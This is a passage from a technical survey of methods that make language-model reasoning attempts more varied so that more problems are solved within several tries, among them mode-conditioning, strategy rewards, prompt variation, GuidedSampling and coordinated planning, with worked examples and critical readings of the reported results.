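| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 37.1% | 43.3% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| MATH, pass@1 | 83.2% | 84.5% |

The largest of these, on AIME 2024 at 16 attempts, is the least certain. Qian and colleagues give 40.2% for the same setting in another comparison. They also tried seven versions of the reward, varying the length of the openings and the way they were compared, and four of the versions did worse on this measure than using no diversity reward.

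On AIME 2025, with up to 256 complete answers sampled per problem, Diverse Parallel Thinking reached 57.0% and Parallel-R1 reached 50.9%. Ordinary GRPO, which generates a single path and has no reward for variety, reached 56.0%. The benchmark has 30 problems, so Diverse Parallel Thinking's lead over GRPO amounts to less than one problem.

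## Training a model to switch between reasoning modes on command

Diverse Parallel Thinking rewards a model for varied openings but doesn't specify what kind of variety. With mode-conditioning, a developer chooses the kind in advance. The developer sorts the training solutions into modes, such as two search procedures or the styles of two teacher models, trains the model to use either mode on command, and then divides the attempts equally between them.

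*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) describes two ways to control which reasoning mode is used. The first is to split the training data by mode and train a separate specialist model on each part. With two modes and 16 attempts, each specialist makes eight. The total training data and computation are the same as for a single model. The second is to train one model on all the data, with a label such as "[Mode 1]" in front of each example. When sampling, each label is then put on half of the prompts.

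Training a separate model for each reasoning mode keeps the modes from mixing, but each model learns from only part of the data, so the algebra examples in one part don't improve a model trained on another. A single model that uses prefixes to select the mode shares what it learns across modes, but it may not follow the prefix reliably, and a small model may not have the capacity for many modes.

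### Why an even split helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p_1$ in the first mode and $p_2$ in the second. If $k$ attempts split evenly, they all fail with probability $(1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}$. Compare this with a model that tosses a fair coin before each attempt to decide which mode to use. Its success rate is the average, $m=(p_1+p_2)/2$, and all its attempts fail with probability $(1-m)^k$. If $d$ is half the difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

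$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)=(1-m)^2-d^2.$$

Raising both sides to the power $k/2$ shows that the even split fails less often whenever the two success rates differ.

Real models do not toss a fair coin. On one problem a model may use the first mode 90% of the time, and on another 10%. Wu and colleagues let this share, $w$, vary at random. Coverage is a concave function of $w$, so by Jensen's inequality its average over different values of $w$ is at most its value at the average $w$. If that average is 1/2,

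$$\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[1-(1-wp_1-(1-w)p_2)^k\right]\le 1-(1-m)^k<1-(1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}.$$

The proof needs the model's choice of mode to be unbiased, meaning that $w$ centres on 1/2 whichever mode is better for the problem at hand. This rules out a model with any skill at choosing. Take success rates of 0.20 and 0.01 and 16 attempts:

| How the attempts divide between the modes | Chance of solving the problem |
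|---|---|
| Eight in each mode | 84.5% |
| A fair coin toss for each attempt | 83.1% |
| The good mode 2% of the time | 19.9% |
| Always the bad mode | 14.9% |
| Always the good mode | 97.2% |

Splitting attempts evenly between the two modes works only slightly better than choosing the mode for each attempt by coin toss. The difference nearly disappears on harder problems. If the success rate is 0.01 in one mode and 0 in the other, 256 attempts solve the problem 72.4% of the time with an even split and 72.3% with a coin toss. The large gains come from problems on which the model would have used the wrong mode nearly every time.

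A model can satisfy the assumption and still do badly. If it uses only one mode on each problem, and that is the good mode half the time, its average $w$ is 1/2, but it solves only 56% of problems like the one in the table. It would have to use the good mode on about 85% of them to match the even split. A model that mixes modes on each problem only needs to draw the good mode about 53% of the time to match it.

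Mode-conditioning therefore limits how many attempts are wasted when a model favors the wrong mode. If only one of two modes works, half the attempts are wasted, so the user needs twice as many as someone who knew the right mode. If only one of ten works, the user needs ten times as many. Without mode-conditioning, a model that draws the only working mode 2% of the time needs about fifty times as many. Whether mode-conditioning is worthwhile depends on how well models choose modes on their own.

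### Two search procedures

Wu and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle Gai and colleagues also used, in which the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Depth-first search follows one line of operations to its end and backs up if it fails. Breadth-first search works through the options at one level before starting the next. With unlimited time, either would find any solution. But the programs that wrote the training data had limited budgets and used rules of thumb to discard unpromising branches, so some problems were solvable by only one of them.

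For each training problem, Wu and colleagues picked a search procedure at random and kept the result if the search succeeded. This left about 163,000 problems, 97,000 with depth-first solutions and 65,000 with breadth-first ones. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these problems. The text of a solution shows which search the model used, so they could count how often it used each one.

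On many test problems, the ordinarily trained models used one of the two searches almost exclusively, though which one varied from problem to problem. Balancing the training data 50–50 made the split less lopsided, but it was still extreme on many problems, and pass@k did not improve. With mode-conditioning, about half the attempts were breadth-first on nearly every problem.

On 500 randomly chosen test problems, separate specialists raised pass@1024 by up to 8 points, while pass@1 stayed about the same or fell slightly. The gain reached 20 points on an adversarial test set, for which Wu and colleagues kept only problems where exactly one of the two search programs succeeded less than 5% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that the ordinary models often committed to the wrong search. If they had usually chosen the right one, forcing half the attempts into the other would have lowered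 coverage. The 8-point figure is a better guide to what a user would gain, because the adversarial set contains only problems where the choice of search matters.

Two separately trained models might cover more problems than one even if their data isn't sorted by mode. To check, Wu and colleagues split the training data at random and trained a model on each half. This sometimes helped, but never did better than splitting by search procedure. So part of the gain may have come from having two models, and the modes added to it. A single model with prefixes beat ordinary training at most sizes but did worse than the specialists.

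### Why balanced data was not enough

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) independently found the same failure and a likely reason for it. They fine-tuned models on GSM8K problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. In one version of the data, each problem had a solution in only one format, while in the other, each problem had solutions in both.

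The overall mix was 50–50 either way. When each problem had only one format, pass@k at large $k$ first rose and then fell sharply during training, and the model became increasingly certain of one format for each test question. When each problem had both, the model's preferences stayed balanced and coverage fell only a little. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model trained on one solution per problem learns spurious cues for when to use code or prose, because the data contain no good reason for the format each problem got.

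Each Countdown problem also came with a single search, so the balanced-data control of Wu and colleagues may have failed for the same reason. A simpler remedy, still untested on Countdown, is to write a solution to every training problem in each mode and then sample as usual. This requires a second solution for every problem, but if the resulting model mixed its modes evenly on each problem, the arithmetic above suggests that it would get nearly all the benefit of an enforced split without any prefixes.

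Nguyen and colleagues also studied how well models choose between modes, using small models that DeepSeek had trained on a mixture of direct solutions and long, self-checking ones. The first word of the chain largely determined which kind followed. "Okay" tended to introduce checking and backtracking, while "To" usually introduced a short, direct solution. When adding numbers in unusual bases, where checking helps, the models mostly answered directly, and forcing them to begin with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they wrote long chains by default, although short ones did better.

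Some models may therefore already have usable mode prefixes. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, until their coverage on GSM8K began to shrink. They then started each attempt with a token drawn uniformly from the eight most likely first tokens. This recovered much of the lost coverage and worked better than raising the temperature, particularly at 8 to 32 attempts. It may not help with problems like the ones Yang found locked.

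### Two teachers

Mathematics has no equivalent of a search label that a program can read from the text, so Wu and colleagues treated each teacher model that wrote solutions as a mode. They took problems from NuminaMath, a large collection for training models in mathematics, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In the prefix version, the label named the teacher whose style the model should follow. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and OLMo2 models with 1 and 7 billion, and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

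Mixing the two teachers' solutions did no better than using the better teacher alone, and sometimes did worse, which is why developers often choose a single teacher. Mode-conditioning made the second teacher useful, raising coverage by up to 10% for the smallest Qwen model and 15% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2. Prefixes generally beat separate specialists, the reverse of the result on Countdown. Wu and colleagues attribute this to shared knowledge, since two ways of solving competition problems have much more in common than two search procedures.

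In the test on harder problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from long chains by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the makers of Qwen. The benchmark was AIME 2025. Ordinary training on both teachers again did no better than training on the better teacher alone. Mode-conditioning needed only 256 attempts to match the coverage that ordinary training reached with 1,024, and its coverage at 1,024 was higher. It helped at every training-set size from 5,000 to 20,000 solutions, and most at 5,000.

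*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Compute Scaling*, which Wu and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports a fourfold saving. An earlier preprint with the same title reported an eightfold saving for the same student, teachers and benchmark, with 128 attempts instead of 256.

Even a fourfold saving in attempts reflects a fairly small difference in coverage. With the typical exponent that Levi fitted, quadrupling the attempts shrinks the unsolved share by a factor of only 1.6. On a benchmark of 30 problems, the saving probably depends on a handful of them.

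Wu and colleagues report the random-partition control only for Countdown, so it is harder to say how much of the gain in mathematics comes from the teachers' different ways of reasoning. The label shows which teacher wrote a solution, but two teachers can use the same approach in different words.

All these results are also measured in pass@k, and a majority vote might not benefit. If one mode is much weaker on a problem, an even split of the samples gives it half the votes, and its wrong answers compete with the right ones from the stronger mode. Wu and colleagues did not test a selector.

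### Finding modes in unlabelled data

Most training sets do not come with modes marked. Wu and colleagues tried to recover them from gradients. For a training problem $x$ with solution $y$ they computed

$$g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which lists how strongly, and in which direction, a change in each of the model's weights $\theta$ would affect the probability of that solution. Two examples that would push the weights the same way are likely to belong together. The list is as long as the model has parameters, so they shortened it with a random projection, which multiplies it by a matrix of random plus and minus ones and roughly preserves the distances between examples. They then grouped the shortened lists into clusters and treated each cluster as a mode.

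When the teachers' names were hidden in the NuminaMath experiment, clustering recovered them with an F1 score of 98.7% (F1 combines the share of correct assignments with the share of each teacher's solutions found). Prefixes based on the clusters then improved coverage by almost the same amount as prefixes based on the real names. The method can therefore find a strong division when there is one, though two teachers with recognisable styles are probably an easy case.

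On NuminaMath data, which has no known modes, conditioning on the gradient clusters raised pass@k on MATH500 by up to 10% over standard training. Wu and colleagues do not describe what the clusters contained. A gradient depends on the problem as well as the solution, so a cluster could just as easily contain geometry problems, or solutions from one source with its own formatting, as solutions that share a way of reasoning. Coverage improved whatever the clusters contained, but the improvement is weak evidence that the method discovered different strategies.

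Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, looked for strategies more directly. They split a trained model into two parts. A router reads the problem and draws a hidden variable $z$, and a generator writes the solution given the problem and $z$. They intend each value of $z$ to represent one strategy.

The original model already predicts its own solutions well without $z$, so a generator can ignore $z$ and still fit the data perfectly, and standard training does not correct this. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore gave more weight to the tokens about which the original model was most uncertain, since strategies often diverge there. They tested the method on algorithmic tasks such as sorting, finding paths through a grid and solving linear equations, where they could identify the strategy in each solution. The hidden variable came to correspond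 to the known strategies even though training used no strategy labels, and reusing a value of $z$ on another problem carried over the strategy. They leave to future work whether $z$ can widen a search for answers, so its effect on coverage is unknown.

### Keeping the modes through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might undo this by narrowing each mode or by teaching the model to ignore its prefix. Wu and colleagues tested only the first possibility. They applied reinforcement learning to an ordinary fine-tuned model and to separate specialists, and compared them on MATH500. Both reached the same pass@1, but the specialists scored higher with two or more attempts. The same happened with a pass@k reward of the general kind that Walder and Karkhanis studied.

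Two models that go through reinforcement learning separately may settle on different solutions by chance, and so cover more together than one model does, whatever modes they started with. A pair of ordinary models trained separately would have been the natural control for this comparison, but Wu and colleagues do not report one. They left prefixes out because they expected the model to need an extra reward for following them.

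Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, supplied a reward of this sort, although nobody defines their modes in advance. Each prompt begins with a strategy number $z$ between 1 and $N$, and the model has to work out for itself what the numbers mean. An attempt earns the usual reward for a correct answer plus a multiple of

$$\sum_t \log\frac{P(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac1N\sum_{z'}P(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})},$$

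where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose there are five strategies, and a token has probability 0.5 under strategy 3 but 0.05 under each of the others. The average is 0.14, so the token adds $\log(0.5/0.14)$, or 1.27, to the reward of an attempt under strategy 3. A token that is equally likely under every strategy adds nothing. The reward thus favours text that gives away its strategy number, and a change of wording can do that as well as a change of method.

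In a toy task with three digits, a small model trained without this reward gave the same answer every time, so its pass@1 and pass@5 were both 79.3%. With the reward, pass@5 rose to 89.7% but pass@1 fell to 39.0%, an extreme case of the trade-off between coverage over several attempts and accuracy on a single one.

On GSM8K the results depended on the model. Shah and colleagues trained with five strategies on 2,000 problems and tested on 500 others. These are the changes in pass@k relative to each model before training:

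| Model | Reward for correct answers only | With the strategy reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2% | −9.8% |

Pass@1 did not fall for the first two models. For Qwen, a measure based on the most common answer among the attempts also rose, by 9.1%, which is some evidence that trained modes can improve majority voting. However, the comparison for Qwen and Llama includes only runs in which training visibly worked, and the gains did not carry over to programming problems. Using more than five strategies brought no clear benefit.

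The distilled model's drop in performance merits some attention because it was the only one of the three that had already learned to write long reasoning chains. Shah and colleagues suggest that its small size and heavy earlier training made it more fragile. In the toy task, too, the strategy reward helped a weaker starting model and slightly hurt a stronger one.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies prefixes to tasks further from mathematics. It trains Qwen3-8B with six numbered roles and rewards each answer for how much its meaning differs from the most similar answer given under another role. An answer earns this reward only if its quality score passes a threshold, which depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt. After training, 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue included 40 distinct ones, more than twice as many as before.

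With that design, the model answers in its ordinary way if the user leaves out the role, and its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was then 10.3 points higher than before training. This would be useful for mathematics as well, because someone who wants a single answer would not have to give up accuracy for variety. However, the diversity tests covered creative writing and scientific ideas, so they provide little evidence about coverage on hard problems.

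### Whether the modes need training at all

A user could also ask for a depth-first search or a proof by contradiction. Wu and colleagues call this unreliable, arguing that it is unclear how to phrase such requests and that models often fail to follow instructions for strategies they rarely use. They may well be right, but none of their experiments includes a model that receives its mode as an instruction without special training. They measured their gains against ordinary sampling, so prompting alone might achieve some unknown part of them.

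In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts can make a model's output more varied, though for stories rather than reasoning chains. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, up to 72 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. A judge model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other attributes, and they measured variety by the entropy of the labels. Asking the instruction-tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, could make their stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models' stories.

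That is evidence that prompts don't fully undo the narrowing in fiction. The result may differ in mathematics, because the request can be more specific than "be different" and variety is useful only if it leads to a correct answer.

Their own remedy resembles mode prefixes, except that the model writes the prefix itself. During pretraining, every document follows a short annotation that gives details such as its topic and field. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer in line with an annotation, but excludes the annotations from the training loss so that their variety does not shrink to that of the fine-tuning data. At inference, the model samples an annotation and then writes an answer to match. In the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety to its base model. The method does not rely on a fixed list of modes, whereas Wu and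 colleagues worked mainly with two. However, it requires changing the pretraining data.

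## Prompting and planning for different approaches

The easiest way to get a model to try different approaches is to change the prompt between attempts. Unlike trained prefixes, this doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works with models available only through an API. The simplest methods add a general role or instruction to the prompt. Others ask a model for ideas about the problem and give each attempt a different one. In the most coordinated methods, a planner writes outlines for several attempts together.

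### Roles, instructions, rephrasings and ideas

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) compares four kinds of added text. A role gives the model a persona, such as a perfectionist or a pragmatist. An instruction describes how to work, for example by writing tests before the code. A rephrasing restates the question, in one version by translating it into Chinese and back. An injected idea is a short hint about the method, which a model writes for each problem.

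In most of their tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had 100 attempts at each problem. As a control, they also added lines from "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, to the prompt. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, the model solved 82.1% with nothing added, 81.6% with the poem, 82.6% with roles and 89.9% with instructions. So changing the prompt was not enough by itself to improve results, and roles did little better than the poem.

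For mathematics they used 100 problems from MATH. Ordinary sampling solved 73. With ideas from GPT-4o-mini itself the figure was 76, with ideas from the older GPT-3.5-turbo it was 74, and with ideas from a pool of four models it was 79. General instructions, which had nothing to do with the particular problem, gained about seven problems, slightly more than the best of the idea methods. (Wang and colleagues report these as gains of 8.2% for the pool and 9.6% for the instructions, but the percentages are relative.)

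A higher temperature also makes attempts more varied, so a comparison at one fixed temperature may overstate the benefit of the prompts. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval, the 164 programming tasks that OpenAI wrote for Codex. The best result with instructions was 2.6% (about four tasks) above the best result without them, and ideas from GPT-3.5-turbo gave an advantage of 1.3% (about two tasks).

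### Two conditions for a gain

Wang and colleagues also proved that varied prompts lower the failure rate if two conditions hold. Let $f$ be the probability that one attempt at a given problem fails with a given prompt. The first condition is that, on every problem at least one prompt can solve, the prompts' values of $\log f$ differ from their mean by at least some constant $\mu$ on average. The second is that using any single prompt for all $N$ attempts gives a failure rate across the whole benchmark of at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the original prompt's.

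Write $F(N)$ for the share of problems still unsolved after $N$ attempts. Under these conditions,

$$F_{\text{varied}}(N)\le\frac{F_{\text{same}}(N)-F_{\text{same}}(\infty)}{1+C_N}+F_{\text{varied}}(\infty),$$

where $C_N$ grows at least in proportion to $\mu^2N/(1+\varepsilon)$. The final term is the share of problems that no prompt can solve, which cannot be larger than the share that the original prompt can't solve.

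The central step is the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means:

$$f_1f_2\cdots f_N\le\frac{f_1^N+f_2^N+\dots+f_N^N}{N}.$$

The left side is the chance that all $N$ attempts fail when each has its own prompt. The right side is the chance that they all fail when the user picks one of the prompts at random and uses it for every attempt. The two sides are equal only if all the prompts have the same failure rate on the problem, which is why the first condition matters. The second condition relates the right side to the original prompt's performance.

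Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Prompt A fails 50% of the time on the first and 90% of the time on the second, and prompt B has the reverse rates. Ten attempts with A all fail 0.1% of the time on the first problem and 35% of the time on the second, so on average 17.5% of the problems remain unsolved. B alone gives the same average. If the user picks A or B at random for each attempt, an attempt fails 70% of the time on either problem, and all ten fail only 2.8% of the time. But if B is worse than A on both problems, with failure rates of 90% and 98%, the random mix leaves 28% unsolved, compared with 17.5% for A alone.

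The theorem doesn't specify the constant in $C_N$, so it can't predict the size of the gain. It is useful in practice as a warning that the two conditions tend to conflict, because text that changes the model's behaviour a lot is also more likely to distract it.

### How close the added text should be to the question

To look for this trade-off, Wang and colleagues added five kinds of text, each more similar to the question than the last: advice on flavouring cakes, general advice on how to study or solve problems, an idea for solving the actual problem, a restatement of the question, and an exact copy of it. With 40 attempts by GPT-4o-mini per problem, coverage in both mathematics and programming rose up to the third kind, the idea for solving the problem, and then fell. The cake advice and the exact copies did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

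The two conditions predict this pattern. Baking advice lowers the quality of each attempt, while a copy of the question hardly changes what the model does. However, only the third kind of text contains a hint about the solution, so the peak could come from the hint rather than the variety.

Another of their experiments partly separates the effect of variety from the help the ideas provide. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker of the two models, wrote 1, 50 or 100 different ideas for each HumanEval task, and GPT-4o-mini used them in its attempts. Coverage was noticeably lower with one idea than with 50 or 100, so variety does seem to matter. Help matters too, since ideas from a stronger model such as DeepSeek-V3 raised coverage further.

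General instructions add almost no compute, because the model writes about as many tokens as before. Generating ideas requires extra calls, and asking for 10 or 50 in one request worked better than asking for one at a time, probably because a model can avoid repeating an idea when the earlier ones are in its context.

The gains were smaller for stronger models. With ideas from the pool of four, Qwen2.5-7B went from 90.9% to 96.3% on HumanEval and Qwen2.5-72B from 96.3% to 98.2%. The larger model had only six tasks left to solve, so its smaller gain may be a ceiling effect, but varied prompts also did not improve results in a test on competition mathematics.

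### Choosing the prompts and dividing the attempts

Instead of trying out prompts by hand, a developer can search for a good set automatically. Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, had GPT-4o write 200 reasoning prompts, using seven existing ones as examples. They measured each prompt's accuracy $u_i$ on a small set of problems with known answers, and turned its text into a vector of length 1 that represents its meaning. Their method then builds a set one prompt at a time, each time adding the one that most increases

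$$\log\det(RR^{\top})+\alpha\sum_i u_i,$$

where the rows of $R$ are the vectors of the chosen prompts. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two prompts it equals $1-c^2$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity, so it is 0.02 for a nearly identical pair with $c=0.99$ and 0.75 for a pair with $c=0.5$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy counts against variety.

In the first version of the paper, Lau and colleagues tested the seven original prompts on MATH with Qwen2-MATH-1.5B, taking a majority vote over seven attempts. Accuracy was 55.76% with no added prompt, an average of 56.55% when all seven attempts shared one of the prompts, and 57.31% when each attempt used a different prompt. About half of the small gain therefore came from having a reasoning prompt at all.

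The mixture of prompts also produced slightly fewer distinct answers, so it may have helped the vote by making the attempts agree more often. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from varied prompts under a majority vote. With the optimised prompts, nine attempts scored nearly ten points higher than one, and three were enough to score slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Most of that gain comes from voting, since ordinary samples also improve with voting.

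Dipper uses the same prompts for every problem. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead ask the model which strategies might suit each problem, in *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*. They first had GPT-4o-mini write 500 chains for each of several AIME problems and used OpenAI's o3 to group the chains by strategy. The most common strategy always had far more chains than all the others combined, and often more than twice as many.

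TTS-Uniform gives each strategy on the model's list the same number of attempts. It then measures the entropy of the answers under each strategy, discards strategies whose answers are too scattered, and takes a majority vote over the rest. With 40 attempts and five strategies, each strategy gets eight. If the eight attempts using geometry give eight different answers, those answers are excluded from the vote.

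Wu, Xu and colleagues argue that a preference for one strategy is harmful only when that strategy is long, because longer solutions have more steps where an error can occur. If the model prefers a short, reliable method, splitting attempts evenly moves some of them to worse methods, and the entropy filter is meant to limit this harm. They report better accuracy across several models and benchmarks. However, the filter cannot catch a strategy that always leads to the same wrong answer, because such a strategy has zero entropy and keeps all its votes.

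### One concept at a time

In *GuidedSampling*, Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025) make the list of ideas more explicit. They ask the model to name one theorem or concept that would help with the problem, without solving it. They then include that concept in the next request and ask for a different one, continuing until the list reaches a set length or the model replies that it has nothing to add. The model then makes an equal number of attempts with each concept, so 100 attempts and five concepts mean 20 per concept.

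Their main example is a MATH problem that asks for the largest value of

$$\frac{x-y}{x^4+y^4+6}$$

over all real $x$ and $y$. Of 1,000 ordinary samples, 892 relied on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and they consistently reached a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling only 77 of 1,000 used it, and the others tried alternatives such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The example shows how repetitive ordinary sampling can be, but the inequality the samples used can solve the problem. Applied to the four numbers $x^4,1,1,1$, it gives $x^4+3\ge 4|x|$, and similarly $y^4+3\ge 4|y|$. Adding the two shows that the denominator is at least $4(x-y)$, so the fraction is at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 at $x=1$, $y=-1$. The samples failed because they misapplied the inequality. A different concept might still help a model avoid this mistake, but a better attempt with the same inequality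 might also work.

Handa and colleagues derive a condition under which guidance beats ordinary sampling. Let $p$ be the ordinary success rate, $r$ the probability that the model names a relevant concept, and $a$ the factor by which a relevant concept multiplies the success rate, at the least. If $s$ is the probability that an attempt has an irrelevant concept and succeeds anyway, the guided success rate is at least $arp+s$, so guidance wins if

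$$(ar-1)p+s>0.$$

Successes with irrelevant concepts are reportedly rare, so the main requirement is $r>1/a$, where $r$ is the fraction of concepts that are relevant and $a$ is the factor by which a relevant concept multiplies the success rate. If a relevant concept doubles the success rate, more than half of the concepts have to be relevant, and if it triples the rate, more than a third do.

This condition depends only on the success rate of a single attempt, so it would hold even if the model named the same excellent concept every time. It is also stricter than necessary for a user with many attempts. In the example with prompts A and B, varying the prompt left the average success rate at 0.3 but cut the share of unsolved problems from 17.5% to 2.8%.

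### How much guidance gains, and where it loses

Averaged over models, GuidedSampling raised pass@50 by 21.8 percentage points on MATH, 11.9 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 11.3 on HumanEval and 3.1 on OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). Handa and colleagues write these gains with percent signs, but they are percentage points, since their mean of 12.0 equals the difference between the overall scores of 48.2% for ordinary sampling and 60.2% for GuidedSampling. The overall relative gain is about 25%.

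The main results come from two models with 3 billion parameters. These are some of the pass@50 scores for other models, together with the commonsense test on which guidance lost:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | GuidedSampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 71.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, MATH | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B, OlympiadBench | 33.2% | 43.5% |
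| Gemma-3-27B, GPQA-Diamond | 70.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CommonSenseQA | 98.9% | 95.7% |

The large gain on GPQA-Diamond is very weak evidence. The questions have four options, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right one within 50 attempts, and anything that varies the answers more will raise pass@50 on such a test. The gains on MATH and OlympiadBench are better evidence, because lucky guesses are much less likely there.

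Even these figures may be somewhat too high, because Handa and colleagues chose the number of concepts that gave the best score for each model and benchmark, while ordinary sampling had no comparable setting to tune. It also isn't clear how much of the gain on MATH comes from variety. When another model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled the main concept in each solution, the average number of different concepts per MATH problem rose only from 3.54 to 3.66. This count misses changes in how evenly the attempts are spread over the concepts, which can be very large, as the example with 892 samples shows. But the small rise is consistent with a simpler explanation, that naming a theorem first makes a small model's attempts better.

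The clearest loss was on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-3B. It generated only 1.13 different concepts per task, so nearly all its attempts at a task followed the same concept. Llama-3.2-3B generated 7.58 on the same benchmark, and its performance improved. When Qwen used Llama's concepts, its pass@50 rose to 83.5%, 3.65 points above ordinary sampling, so Qwen could evidently follow good concepts but not generate them. On CommonSenseQA, the problem is probably that everyday questions have no theorems to name.

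Listing more concepts also leaves fewer attempts for each, and concepts later in the list tend to be weaker. Attempts using the first concept were correct 19.8% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the fifth. In most settings, pass@50 rose and then declined as the list grew.

A majority vote over GuidedSampling's attempts was right 35.9% of the time on average, against 32.8% for ordinary attempts. The whole difference comes from one of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, Llama on HumanEval. On the other seven, GuidedSampling did better on two, tied on one and did worse on four.

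Handa and colleagues then used guided solutions as training data, which made the effect of variety easier to see. They took 10,000 mathematics problems and kept the chains that reached the correct answer. In one version of the data, each example contained a list of several concepts, a choice of one, and a solution using it. Llama-3.2-3B trained on these examples had almost the same pass@1 on MATH as when it trained on ordinary samples (38.0% against 37.6%), but its pass@5 was 60.1% instead of 44.8%. Because pass@1 barely changed, better hints can't explain the gain at five attempts. Training on solutions from Tree-of-Thoughts, a search over partial solutions that takes more compute, gave a pass@5 of 56.6%.

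### Planning several attempts together

Showing a model all its earlier solutions can hurt its performance, even if a list of earlier concepts helps it find new ones. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 performed worse when they wrote attempts one after another in the same context than when they wrote them separately. This was mostly because they explored fewer solutions, as they tended to copy patterns from the earlier attempts. This is a good reason to share only short plans and write the solutions separately.

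In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a planner reads the problem and writes four outlines in a single list. A reasoning model, called the executor, then attempts the problem four times, each time with a different outline and without seeing the others. Larger numbers of attempts repeat the whole procedure, so 64 attempts use 16 separate lists.

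Coordinating attempts can raise pass@k even if no single attempt gets better. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ for independent attempts. At best, no two attempts succeed together, and pass@k is $\min(kp,1)$. With $p=0.1$ and $k=4$, pass@k is 0.34 for independent attempts and 0.40 in the best case.

These numbers fit a simple case in which one of four approaches to a problem works 40% of the time and the others never work. A model that picks an approach at random for each attempt succeeds 10% of the time per attempt, and has a 34% chance of solving the problem within four attempts. A planner that assigns each approach to one of the four attempts has a 40% chance.

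The benefit of avoiding overlap within each group of four nearly disappears over many groups. The probability that the problem remains unsolved is $(1-4p)^{16}$ after 16 groups in the ideal arrangement and $(1-p)^{64}$ after 64 independent attempts. These differ by at most 1.3 percentage points for any $p$. Any larger gain at 64 attempts has to come from outlines that change the success rate, for example by leading the executor to an approach it would almost never have chosen.

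Wu, Bai and colleagues also analyse such a case, in which three quarters of the problems are of one type, a quarter are of another, and the model can't tell them apart. One method solves the first type 40% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and the other method does the reverse. Training for single attempts favours the first method on every problem, because its average success rate is 30.5%, against 11.5% for the second. With 16 attempts, using only the first method solves 82% of the problems. The best split, nine attempts with the first method and seven with the second, solves 99%.

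The size of that gap depends on the assumption that ordinary sampling never uses the second method. If the model used that method by chance in a tenth of its attempts, it would solve 90%.

### Who should write the outlines

When Wu, Bai and colleagues asked the reasoning models for several outlines, the models tended to settle on one strategy early and start solving the problem. The corresponding base models listed more varied strategies, so the untrained version of the method uses Qwen3-1.7B-Base or Qwen3-4B-Base as the planner and the reasoning version of Qwen3 as the executor. The planner's prompt forbids calculation and declares any output containing it invalid.

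A planner can still propose varied approaches that are unlikely to work. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) addresses this with a prompt for programming problems. The model first writes a decision tree whose main branches are fundamentally different strategies, then picks the four paths that best combine variety with likelihood of success.

Wu, Bai and colleagues instead train the planner by reinforcement learning. For each training problem, the planner writes 16 lists of four outlines, and an executor with fixed weights attempts the problem with every outline. Each list receives a pass@k reward similar to Walder and Karkhanis's, but here the planner writes each outline with the earlier ones from the same list in its context.

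During this training the executor may write only 4,000 tokens per solution, although it gets 10,000 in the final tests. The shorter limit saves compute and makes the reward a better measure of the outline's quality, because the executor has less room to recover from a bad outline. In one example, an outline for a problem about a circle tangent to a parabola recommends setting the discriminant of a quadratic to zero, but the equation is quartic. The executor struggles with it for a while, then switches to calculus and gets the right answer, so the faulty outline would earn a reward.

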